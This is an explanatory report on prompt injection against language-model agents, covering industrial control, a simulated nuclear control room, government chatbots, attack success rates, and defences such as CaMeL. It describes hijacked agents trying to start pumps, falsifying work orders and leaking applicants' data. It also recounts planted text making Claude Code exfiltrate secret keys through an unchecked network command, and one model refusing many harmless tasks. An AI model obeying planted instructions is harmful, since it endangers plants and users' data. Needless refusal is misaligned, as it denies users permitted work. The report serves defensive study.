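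The models ranged from Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to OpenAI's GPT-5. One text worked unchanged on the four open-weight models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different text, and GPT-5 took the most effort. Because veganmosfet revised the attacks until they worked and did not measure success rates, the tests show that each model could fail but not how often. All six models are now at least a year old.

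veganmosfet recommends removing every tool that can change a setting and also disabling such changes in the control software itself. A read-only assistant could still misreport whether a pump was running, but it could not start one.

A hijacked agent might also find a route to the equipment on its own. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, AI models reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment.

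The test shows what capable models can do once they have an attacker's goal and tools, but it did not involve injection. An office assistant that can only read email and write summaries lacks those tools. A coding agent on an engineer's computer may have some of them, and planted text can hijack it, as in the Friendly Fire test.

### Advice that a person carries out

At most sites, an LLM is more likely to write a document than to operate a pump. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested injections against six document-writing tasks: product records, chemical hazard summaries, maintenance work orders, summaries of suppliers' offers, quality inspection reports and customs classifications. They invented the source documents and planted instructions either in them or at the end of the prompt. Software then searched each output for signs that the instruction had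 worked.

Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 57.0% for instructions inside a source document, which is where a supplier could put them, and 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. But these averages depend heavily on the choice of models. Three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 each failed more than 80% of the time, GPT-4o failed 55.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet only 10.7%. (The paper gives Sonnet's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.)

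Falsification, in which the injected text replaces a true fact with a false one, worked best. It succeeded in 97% of attempts on maintenance orders and 45% of attempts on Claude Sonnet across all the tasks. Watson and colleagues suggest that it resembles the corrections users often ask for. A supplier can also deceive a plant without injection, by printing a wrong figure in its manual. Injection gives the attacker an added advantage when the manual looks right to a person and only the LLM's work order is wrong.

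Instructions to leave something out succeeded in 78% of attempts on quality inspection reports but only 27% on maintenance orders. A defect left out of a report may be harder for a reader to notice than a wrong number.

Claude Sonnet sometimes spotted an attack and wrote a warning in the document. In one supplier's offer it ignored an instruction to change the price to one cent and reported the attempt. In another case it warned about a confidential reference number that seemed out of place, but printed the number in the warning.

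The study had no human readers, so it didn't measure how often a technician would act on a corrupted order. An experienced technician would probably question a pressure setting at twice the usual level, but might accept one that was 10% too high.

### LLMs in a nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs as operators of a simulated nuclear plant, a job that people do in real plants. Five LLM operators with different roles, all using the same model, ran the plant, which consisted only of text and numbers. Another LLM attacked them through messages. It posed as an outside authority, a manager or a supplier, or spoke through a compromised assistant that the operators could consult. It could send up to ten messages per session and learned a little about the effect of each one before sending the next.

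An attack counted as successful if the simulated plant lost any of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determined this from the plant's state, so no one had to judge the wording of an answer. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. They also ran new attacks on two of the models, with and without ten added guardrails, such as requiring a second operator's agreement or a reference to a written procedure.

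| Model | Recorded attacks | New attacks, no added guardrails | New attacks, all ten guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 27.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 36.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best against the recorded attacks and worst against the new ones. Unlike new attacks, recorded ones can't change in response to what the operators do, so a plant that tested its system only with old attacks could badly underestimate the risk. Some of the gap may exist because the researchers filtered the recorded attacks before using them.

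They conclude that the same guardrails can help one model and harm another. The harm is doubtful, since the rise for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 36.4% to 38.5% could easily be chance. It is clearer that the guardrails gave that model no noticeable protection. The models differed most when the team included an LLM safety adviser and all the guardrails were on. Under those conditions, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 43.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5 when the simulated plant started from normal operation. The adviser running on Claude approved many requests from impostors that the one running on GPT vetoed. Each figure comes from 72 sessions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

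Fixed rules in the simulator's code also had limits. They blocked every request to silence certain alarms, whichever model made it. Yet 42.2% of the new attacks aimed at silencing one of these alarms in the Claude Haiku 4.5 plant still ended with a lost safety function, presumably because the pressure on the operators led them into some other mistake.

No recorded attack defeated all four models, although 50 of the 149 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues calculate that requiring all four models to approve every action would have stopped every recorded attack. The researchers treat this as a best case, because an attacker who knew that all four had to approve could write text to fool them all, and the Friendly Fire attack did carry over from one model to others.

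None of these rates is an estimate of the danger to a real reactor. The simulator doesn't reproduce reactor physics in detail, and a simple program stood in for the human who approves major actions. People also fall for impostors, and the study had no human team for comparison.

### Checking an action before it happens

A control system can also check what an LLM's commands would do, even if the LLM itself remains vulnerable. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built such a check for a standard test grid with 14 connection points.

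1. The LLM proposes one action in a fixed format, such as disconnecting a line or changing a generator's output.
2. Conventional software calculates how power would flow through the grid after that action.
3. The software releases the command only if the grid would stay connected and within its limits. Otherwise it does nothing and alerts a human operator.

In symbols, the software releases action *a* only if

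*f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*

where *x* is the current state of the grid, *f* predicts the state after the action, and *S* is the set of safe states. The check never processes the injected text, so clever wording can't get past it.

Rafy used a simple program in place of an LLM, and it proposed unsafe actions in 421 of 500 simulated attacks. A check of the command's format let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious phrases let through 210, and TwinGridShield let through none. But Rafy used the same model of the grid to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them, so TwinGridShield's result only confirms that the code followed its own rules.

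The more useful results come from tests that gave the check wrong information. Rafy found that the check approved 5.63% of the unsafe actions when the true demand at each point differed from the measured demand by up to 20%. It approved 30.09% when the lines could carry 20% less power than the records showed.

Those errors were random or uniform. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, asked what happens if an attacker corrupts the information that both the agent and its check use. The study simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage, so the operator must decide whether an installation may safely export more.

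Suppose the voltage on one street is 104% of its normal level, the limit is 105%, and a request would add two percentage points. (These numbers are invented.) An attacker falsifies the solar companies' data so that the voltage appears to be 102.5%. The agent predicts 104.5% and proposes approval. The check uses the same data and gets the same result, so it passes the proposal. The true voltage then rises to 106%.

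Under this kind of attack, an ordinary check approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Standard tests for bad data missed the falsified readings because the attacker had made them consistent with the other measurements. Xia then designed a check that also consults up to four electricity meters outside the attacker's control and requires that

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

In the example, the meter shows 104% and the sum comes to 106%, so the check refuses the request. In the simulation, this version approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests and refused 22% of the safe ones, though all the safe requests it refused were within 1% of the limit, where the decision is hardest.

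The meter readings must be able to override the suspect data. When Xia added the same readings to the general estimate of the grid's state, the false data outweighed them. At comparable settings, that method approved 32% of the unsafe requests, while the separate check approved 8%.

Attacks designed around the new check were more successful, getting 87% of unsafe requests past an early version that still used the solar companies' data to predict the rise in voltage. After Xia replaced that data with the operator's own settings, 20% got through. Meter readings can also be misleading, because the check relies on the utility's records of how the meters are wired. When those records contained certain errors, the new check approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary check.

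The attacks described so far used false numbers, but Xia also tested injected text on agents running Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 that could consult the meters themselves. Without injected text, the agents usually consulted the meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data broke the voltage limit. Xia then added a note, supposedly from a company that manages solar installations, claiming that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without consulting a meter. Sonnet approved one, after consulting meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none.

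Three approvals are too few to give a reliable rate, but the separate check would have blocked all three because the note had no influence on it. In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could choose whether to call the check as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, and making the call compulsory did not reduce the number of violations. A compulsory check protects against notes that persuade an agent to skip it, which these notes rarely did.

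### What the nine agencies advise

Four pieces of advice in the December 2025 guidance bear on these attacks. The most quoted is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. CISA and its partners say this because LLMs are unreliable and, in particular, tend to invent plausible but false information. The guidance lists prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk.

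Injection is a better argument for the rule than accidental error, the reason the agencies gave. If accidental error were the only problem, a plant could fairly drop the rule once a model made fewer mistakes than a tired operator. But an attacker can still cause a model that almost never errs by accident to fail at a chosen moment, and the model's average error rate would not measure that risk.

They also advise plants to send data out of the OT network to the AI, preferably through one-way transfers, without giving the AI standing access to that network. A plant built this way would have been safe from the pump attack, but an operator could still act on a false recommendation from the AI inside the OT network. The exported data may also contain injected text, which Rafy says an attacker could put in equipment descriptions, maintenance tickets and comments on alarms.

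The agencies want a human in the loop when AI actively controls equipment. The engineer who clicked "always accept" shows how that protection can weaken. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It suggests training them to check the AI against other sensors and against what they see and hear themselves. Xia's meters follow the same principle, since a person who looks only at the AI's summary adds little to the check.

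Finally, plant operators should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, and should decide in advance what will trigger the switch. This helps when an AI system fails visibly, but a plausible false recommendation might not trigger the switch.

All of this advice is voluntary.

### What physical safety systems can stop

Many hazardous plants have protection that works separately from the control system. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring. A protective relay disconnects an overloaded power line, and a safety controller with its own sensors can shut down a chemical process. None of these devices takes instructions from an LLM. If injected text led an LLM to start the wrong pump, a relief valve could still keep a pipe from bursting. The worst accidents would therefore usually require a second failure.

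This protection depends on its separation from the rest of the plant. In 2017 attackers planted malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. Anyone who hijacked an AI agent with permission to reprogram safety controllers would have a similar opportunity.

Safety systems also do little to keep a service running. They typically protect people and equipment by shutting something down, which is what an attacker who wants a blackout is trying to do. In December 2015, hackers took over operators' workstations at Ukrainian power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. Opening a breaker doesn't overload anything, so a protective relay wouldn't prevent it. Similarly, a relief valve wouldn't react to a pump that wore out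 early from running at the wrong times, or to a treatment process that wasted chemicals while staying within its limits.

Injected text can also weaken a safety system through work orders. Technicians set and test relief valves according to these orders, which an LLM may now write. If injected text caused an order to list too high an opening pressure, the technician would set the valve wrongly and then test it against the same wrong figure. Technicians could avoid this by taking the pressure from the plant's approved engineering records, as long as no LLM had rewritten those records.

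## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Published attack success rates for models released in 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread arises because the tests differ in who designed the attacks, how many attempts attackers got, and which safeguards were on.

### How a test works

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. To test whether an email assistant resists prompt injection, a tester gives it a task, such as summarising an inbox, and plants an instruction in one of the emails telling it to forward last month's messages to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends them, which a program can check. The tester then repeats the test with other tasks and other planted instructions.

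The success rate depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's account of the tests it ran on a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. It includes a coding test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against another model, Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded, or about 214 of 8,000. The attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 67.5%. The rate per attempt is more relevant to an applicant who submits one file, and the rate per scenario is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

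Tests also differ in whether the attacks can change. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, so it is easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison between models. In an adaptive test, attackers use their knowledge of the defence to design an attack and revise it until it works. Anthropic warns that static tests "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the simulated nuclear control room.

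### Training and filtering

Developers have two main defences that act on the model or its input. The first is to train the model to rank instructions by source. They create examples in which a lower-ranked text, such as an email, contradicts a higher-ranked text, such as the operator's instructions, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one.

An attacker can exploit the cues that the trained model relies on. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) describes Policy Puppetry, a technique from the security company HiddenLayer in which a single prompt, written to look like a file of policy settings, got past models from all the major developers. This was a jailbreak, but it worked by imitating a style, like the injections that Ye and colleagues tested.

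The second defence is a detector, a separate program that examines text before the main model acts on it. It is often a smaller language model that estimates how likely the text is to contain an injected instruction. The software then blocks or flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks or flags more harmless documents.

A small detector may not understand everything the main model can. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may follow an instruction in a language or encoding that its detector can't read. Patil cites tests by the security company Mindgard in which simple changes to the characters in a text evaded six popular detection products, in some cases every time.

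Even a detector that interprets the text correctly may fail to identify what the user wants. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The model should treat that instruction as content if the user wants a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user has asked it to follow the document's instructions.

### What testers found in 2025

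Three results from 2025 made researchers distrust low success rates. In January the US AI Safety Institute reported tests of agent hijacking in which existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks that its testers developed for the same agent succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the success rate, since a model doesn't respond the same way every time.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Patil reports that adaptive attacks beat them more than 90% of the time. The paper covered jailbreaks as well as prompt injection, and the researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

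The third was a public red-teaming competition backed by the UK AI Security Institute. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and although only roughly 3% worked, that was more than 60,000 successful attacks.

Developers have since made their models much harder to hijack with known attacks, but new attacks can still succeed often.

### Results for 2026 models

The broadest comparison is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the American institute's successor) and model developers. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent could leak private data, destroy files or make an unwanted payment. The attacks are fixed, and the score is the chance that at least one succeeds within a given number of attempts.

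Anthropic reports that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 after one attempt and a 1.0% chance after 15. The figures for Opus 5 are 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but the other models may have had such protections.

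These scores can change even when the model doesn't. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the attack success rate against Opus 5 on this benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September it was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and began testing the model with a feature that sends some requests to older models.

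Anthropic's system card also includes results from tougher tests. In the first three rows below, the attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns to improve its attacks. In the last row, they were fixed attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model. The percentages are shares of all attempts, with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
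|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first version of Shade | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger version | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Operating a computer screen | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Web browsing | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

The safeguards in the first three rows are probes, Anthropic's detectors for injected text. The browsing test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Because the scenarios and attackers differ, the table does not show that browsing is safer than coding.

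The two coding rows are comparable because both versions of Shade attacked the same models in the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. With the probes on, the stronger version still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The first result alone would have made Opus 5 look fairly secure.

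Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained Shade on the scenarios it would attack, and 200 attempts would give most real defenders time to notice. A hostile intelligence service could gain part of Shade's advantage by practising on a commercial copy of the model, but it would still have to guess the target's instructions and tools. The test may have been too easy in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the first version of Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. Training it against the new models might have produced a better attacker.

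Fable 5.1's coding results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the system passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijacking. That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 could have resisted the attacks in the requests it didn't answer, since the classifier had removed those that looked most like hacking.

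OpenAI's results can't be ranked against those in the table because the tests were different. In April, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only with known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. OpenAI also reports robustness, for which higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The second figure implies that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks worked.

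Newer Claude models have come out since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November. Agencies with millions of files may prefer a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and screen tasks. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

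Governments often run models older than these, such as GPT-4o in the Home Office's asylum tools and GPT-4.1 in StateChat. Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions, so a model could score well on it and still leave an earlier refusal out of a visa summary.

### When an attacker keeps trying

The formula for a state that sends several agents to the border also applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

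1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the attacker can make 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and the 2026 tests show how much the formula's predictions can differ from measured rates. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The table compares this result and three of Anthropic's coding results, all from the first version of Shade, with the formula's predictions for 200 attempts.

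| Test | Success per attempt | Predicted chance of at least one success | Actual share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, no probes | 2.68% | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 98.4% | 45.0% |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.39% | 54% | 27.5% |

In all four cases the formula predicts too many broken scenarios, because successes cluster in the scenarios that are easy to break, while every attempt on some others fails. Suppose half of all targets are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target have a 43% chance of at least one success, not the 63% the formula predicts. For the same reason, a regulator who ran thousands of attempts on a few scenarios would learn less than the number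 of attempts suggests.

By contrast, when an attacker learns from failure, each attempt has a better chance than the last, so a formula based on the first attempt's success rate gives too low an answer. The US institute's new attacks and the stronger version of Shade show how much better an attacker can get.

An agency that detects one injection can search for others and block their source, but this works only if the attacker makes the attempts where the agency can see them. If a forger practises at home and fails 199 times, the visa office sees only the 200th attempt, which is much more likely to succeed than the average attempt.

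Attempts on several ministries that share a model are not independent either. The same text is more likely to fail everywhere, and also more likely to work everywhere, than if the targets were independent. The formula gives only the chance of at least one success, so it would not show the greater risk that the text works everywhere.

### Combinations that benchmarks miss

A low attack success rate on a benchmark applies only to the kinds of attack the benchmark includes. In November 2026 Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, proposed nine dimensions for describing an attack, each with two categories. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to the invented visa letter, whose hidden sentence tells the model to leave out an earlier refusal.

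| Dimension | The two categories | The visa letter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted by the system | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One text, or several that work together | One text |
| Visibility | Visible to the user, or hidden | Hidden |
| Readability | Plain, or needs decoding or translation | Plain |
| Condition | Always active, or only if something happens | Always active |
| Lasting change | None, or alters the agent's memory or settings | None |
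| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task, or related | Related |
| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only the content | Only the content |
| User's task | Disrupted, or still completed correctly | Disrupted |

Each dimension changes which defences can work. A detector that checks documents one at a time may miss an attack split between two of them. A control that limits the agent to summarising won't stop the visa letter, because that attack works by making the summary false. An instruction triggered only by a certain request may have no effect during a test and then take effect months later.

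The nine dimensions allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks and found that most benchmarks cover only a small share of these combinations. The typical attack is a single, visible, plainly worded text that is always active and leaves no lasting change. Even with all nine benchmarks combined, about 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories (13%) never occur together.

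A benchmark can contain many attacks but cover few scenarios. The LLMail-Inject benchmark contains 208,095 different attacks from a public competition, but they all belong to four scenarios involving an email assistant. Testing a model on all of them would reveal a lot about those scenarios but very little about other attacks, such as those that plant a false rule in an agent's memory.

To test whether models fail where benchmarks have gaps, Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and generated versions with different properties. Some of the new versions succeeded where the original cases had not. An agency could use the same method to build tests from the attacks it is likely to face. A visa office would need tests with hidden, on-topic instructions that change only the content of a summary, while an intelligence agency would also want tests with attacks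 split across several reports.

### A proposal for government chatbots

Patil designed CivicShield for chatbots that answer the public's questions about matters such as benefits, taxes and licences. The main threat there is a user who spreads an attack over several messages, each of which looks harmless. CivicShield has seven layers:

1. limits on which data and services each session can use
2. checks on the form of incoming text
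3. a filter that judges what the user is trying to do
4. rules about how a conversation may develop from one message to the next
5. detection of unusual behaviour
6. a comparison of answers from several models
7. referral of doubtful cases to a person

Patil tested layers 2 to 5 in a simulation without real attackers. Many of the 1,436 scenarios came from public collections of harmful requests, so they mostly tested resistance to jailbreaks rather than to instructions hidden in documents. The four layers detected 72.9% of the attacks, including every attack of two kinds that build up gradually over a conversation.

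They also raised false alarms on 13.8% of harmless messages. A service that received 10,000 harmless messages a day would stop or flag about 1,380. Patil reduces the rate to 2.9% by flagging doubtful messages instead of blocking them, but a person or another system then has to handle the flagged messages.

Detection was worse on tests that Patil hadn't written. CivicShield caught 70.0% of the requests Patil wrote in the style of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, but only 47.0% of the benchmark's actual requests. Patil treats this gap as a reason for independent testing. Attackers who studied the system would probably lower the detection rate further.

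CivicShield mainly argues that an attack has to get through every layer of defense to succeed. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, 0.1% would get through all three. Patil accepts that layers can share weaknesses but estimates that the full design could make successful attacks ten to a hundred times rarer than a single layer would.

Anthropic's results suggest that the benefit of an extra layer is hard to predict. Against the stronger version of Shade, adding the probes cut the attack success rate by 80% on Opus 5 but by only 19% on Sonnet 5 (from 19.47% to 15.76%). Attacks that beat Sonnet 5 apparently tended to beat the probes too. If attacks that get past one of CivicShield's layers also tend to get past the others, multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would greatly overstate its safety.

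## Can system design contain a model that has been hijacked?

Training and filters don't always stop a model from obeying planted text, so many security engineers now assume that it sometimes will and limit what it can do when that happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A program can request to open a file, but the operating system decides whether to allow it.

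The approach relies on two old principles. *Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. *Isolation* means running the system in a closed environment where it can reach only what its owner has put there. Both depend on software outside the model that checks every request, because attackers look for any request that goes unchecked. In one of the paper's cases, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common network test. Text planted in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and send them out through that test.

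A login alone is a poor limit on what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. An agent that uses a visa officer's login can open every file the officer can, including files its task does not require.

### Two out of three

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that attackers can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadened this into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

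- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. Meta's rule covers sensitive systems as well as private data, which matters for infrastructure. In the test where an emailed salary request made Claude try to start a pump, the attacker needed no private data, so the danger falls outside Willison's list but within Meta's rule, since a plant's control software is a sensitive system.

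Removing any one property blocks some harms and leaves others.

| Property removed | Example | What planted text can't do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | An assistant that reads only the ministry's own rules | Reach the model directly | An official copies outside text into the rules |
| Private data and sensitive systems | A tool that searches foreign news from an isolated computer | Steal secrets or alter important records | The tool's report is slanted |
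| Changing things and communicating externally | A tool that only shows visa summaries on an officer's screen | Send the file out or change the case | The summary omits an earlier refusal |

Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover "lower consequence" results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. That ranking makes sense for a personal email assistant, but a false answer may be the worst result in a visa office or an intelligence agency.

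### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Many useful agents need all three properties. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which divides the work so that no single model has all three. CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model can use tools and another reads untrusted text.

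*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with the small task of finding Bob's email address in a team's messages and telling him when a meeting starts.

1. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets Bob's address from them and emails him. The planner never sees the messages.
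2. Conventional software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. Another model, the reader, receives the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may see it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits those tags.
5. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, which is a piece of ordinary code that examines the action, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the action.

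Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole conversation to a stranger. The instruction may hijack the model that reads the messages, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding. A subtler attacker could plant a false address for Bob, and the program would then run as planned but email the wrong person. A policy against writing to addresses from untrusted text would prevent this, but it would also block the task when the address is genuine.

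CaMeL's main guarantee is called control-flow integrity. If *u* is the user's request and *d* is the outside text, an ordinary agent chooses each action by looking at *u* and *d* together. CaMeL's planner writes a program *P* from *u* alone, and the interpreter then runs

actions = *P*ᵤ(*d*)

Outside text can affect the program's values and which of its branches runs, but it can't add a step. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the model that reads the text.

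The protection of data is weaker, because it depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a public value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret condition holds. CaMeL marks the value as secret when the change happens. If the change doesn't happen, the value stays marked as public, even though "yes" now reveals that the condition was false. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its tracking rules sound with the proof checker Lean.

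### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but it makes the model much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59.

CaMeL also resists attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that revised its text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

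In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tasks among several cooperating agents, each with its own CaMeL protection.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
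| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the other 45, CaMeL lowered Fable 5's completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

With GPT-4.1, the model behind StateChat, CaMeL removed almost all of the vulnerability to these attacks but halved the number of tasks completed. GPT-5.5's task completion fell much less, but it had resisted every attack without CaMeL. Newer models may still need CaMeL, because these attacks were fixed and did not adapt to the model.

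Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so the losses in the table come mostly from planning before seeing what the tools return. When a search returns something unexpected, an ordinary agent can try another approach, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner wrote that approach into the program. Stronger models tend to lose fewer tasks this way.

Policies separately reduce the number of tasks the system completes. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning the policies on roughly halved the number it completed, to 18 of 48. A rule against paying account numbers found in files stops a fraud, but it also prevents an official from paying a genuine invoice. A better model can't solve this problem, because the rule is working as intended.

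Yet some attacks succeed when CaMeL runs without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain. In the other 47, the attacker could exploit steps already in the plan, for example by changing the details of a payment. CaMeL without policies also failed twice among the 97, which should have been easy to block. The user had asked it to follow a file's instructions, so the planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file.

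### Connecting protected agents

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

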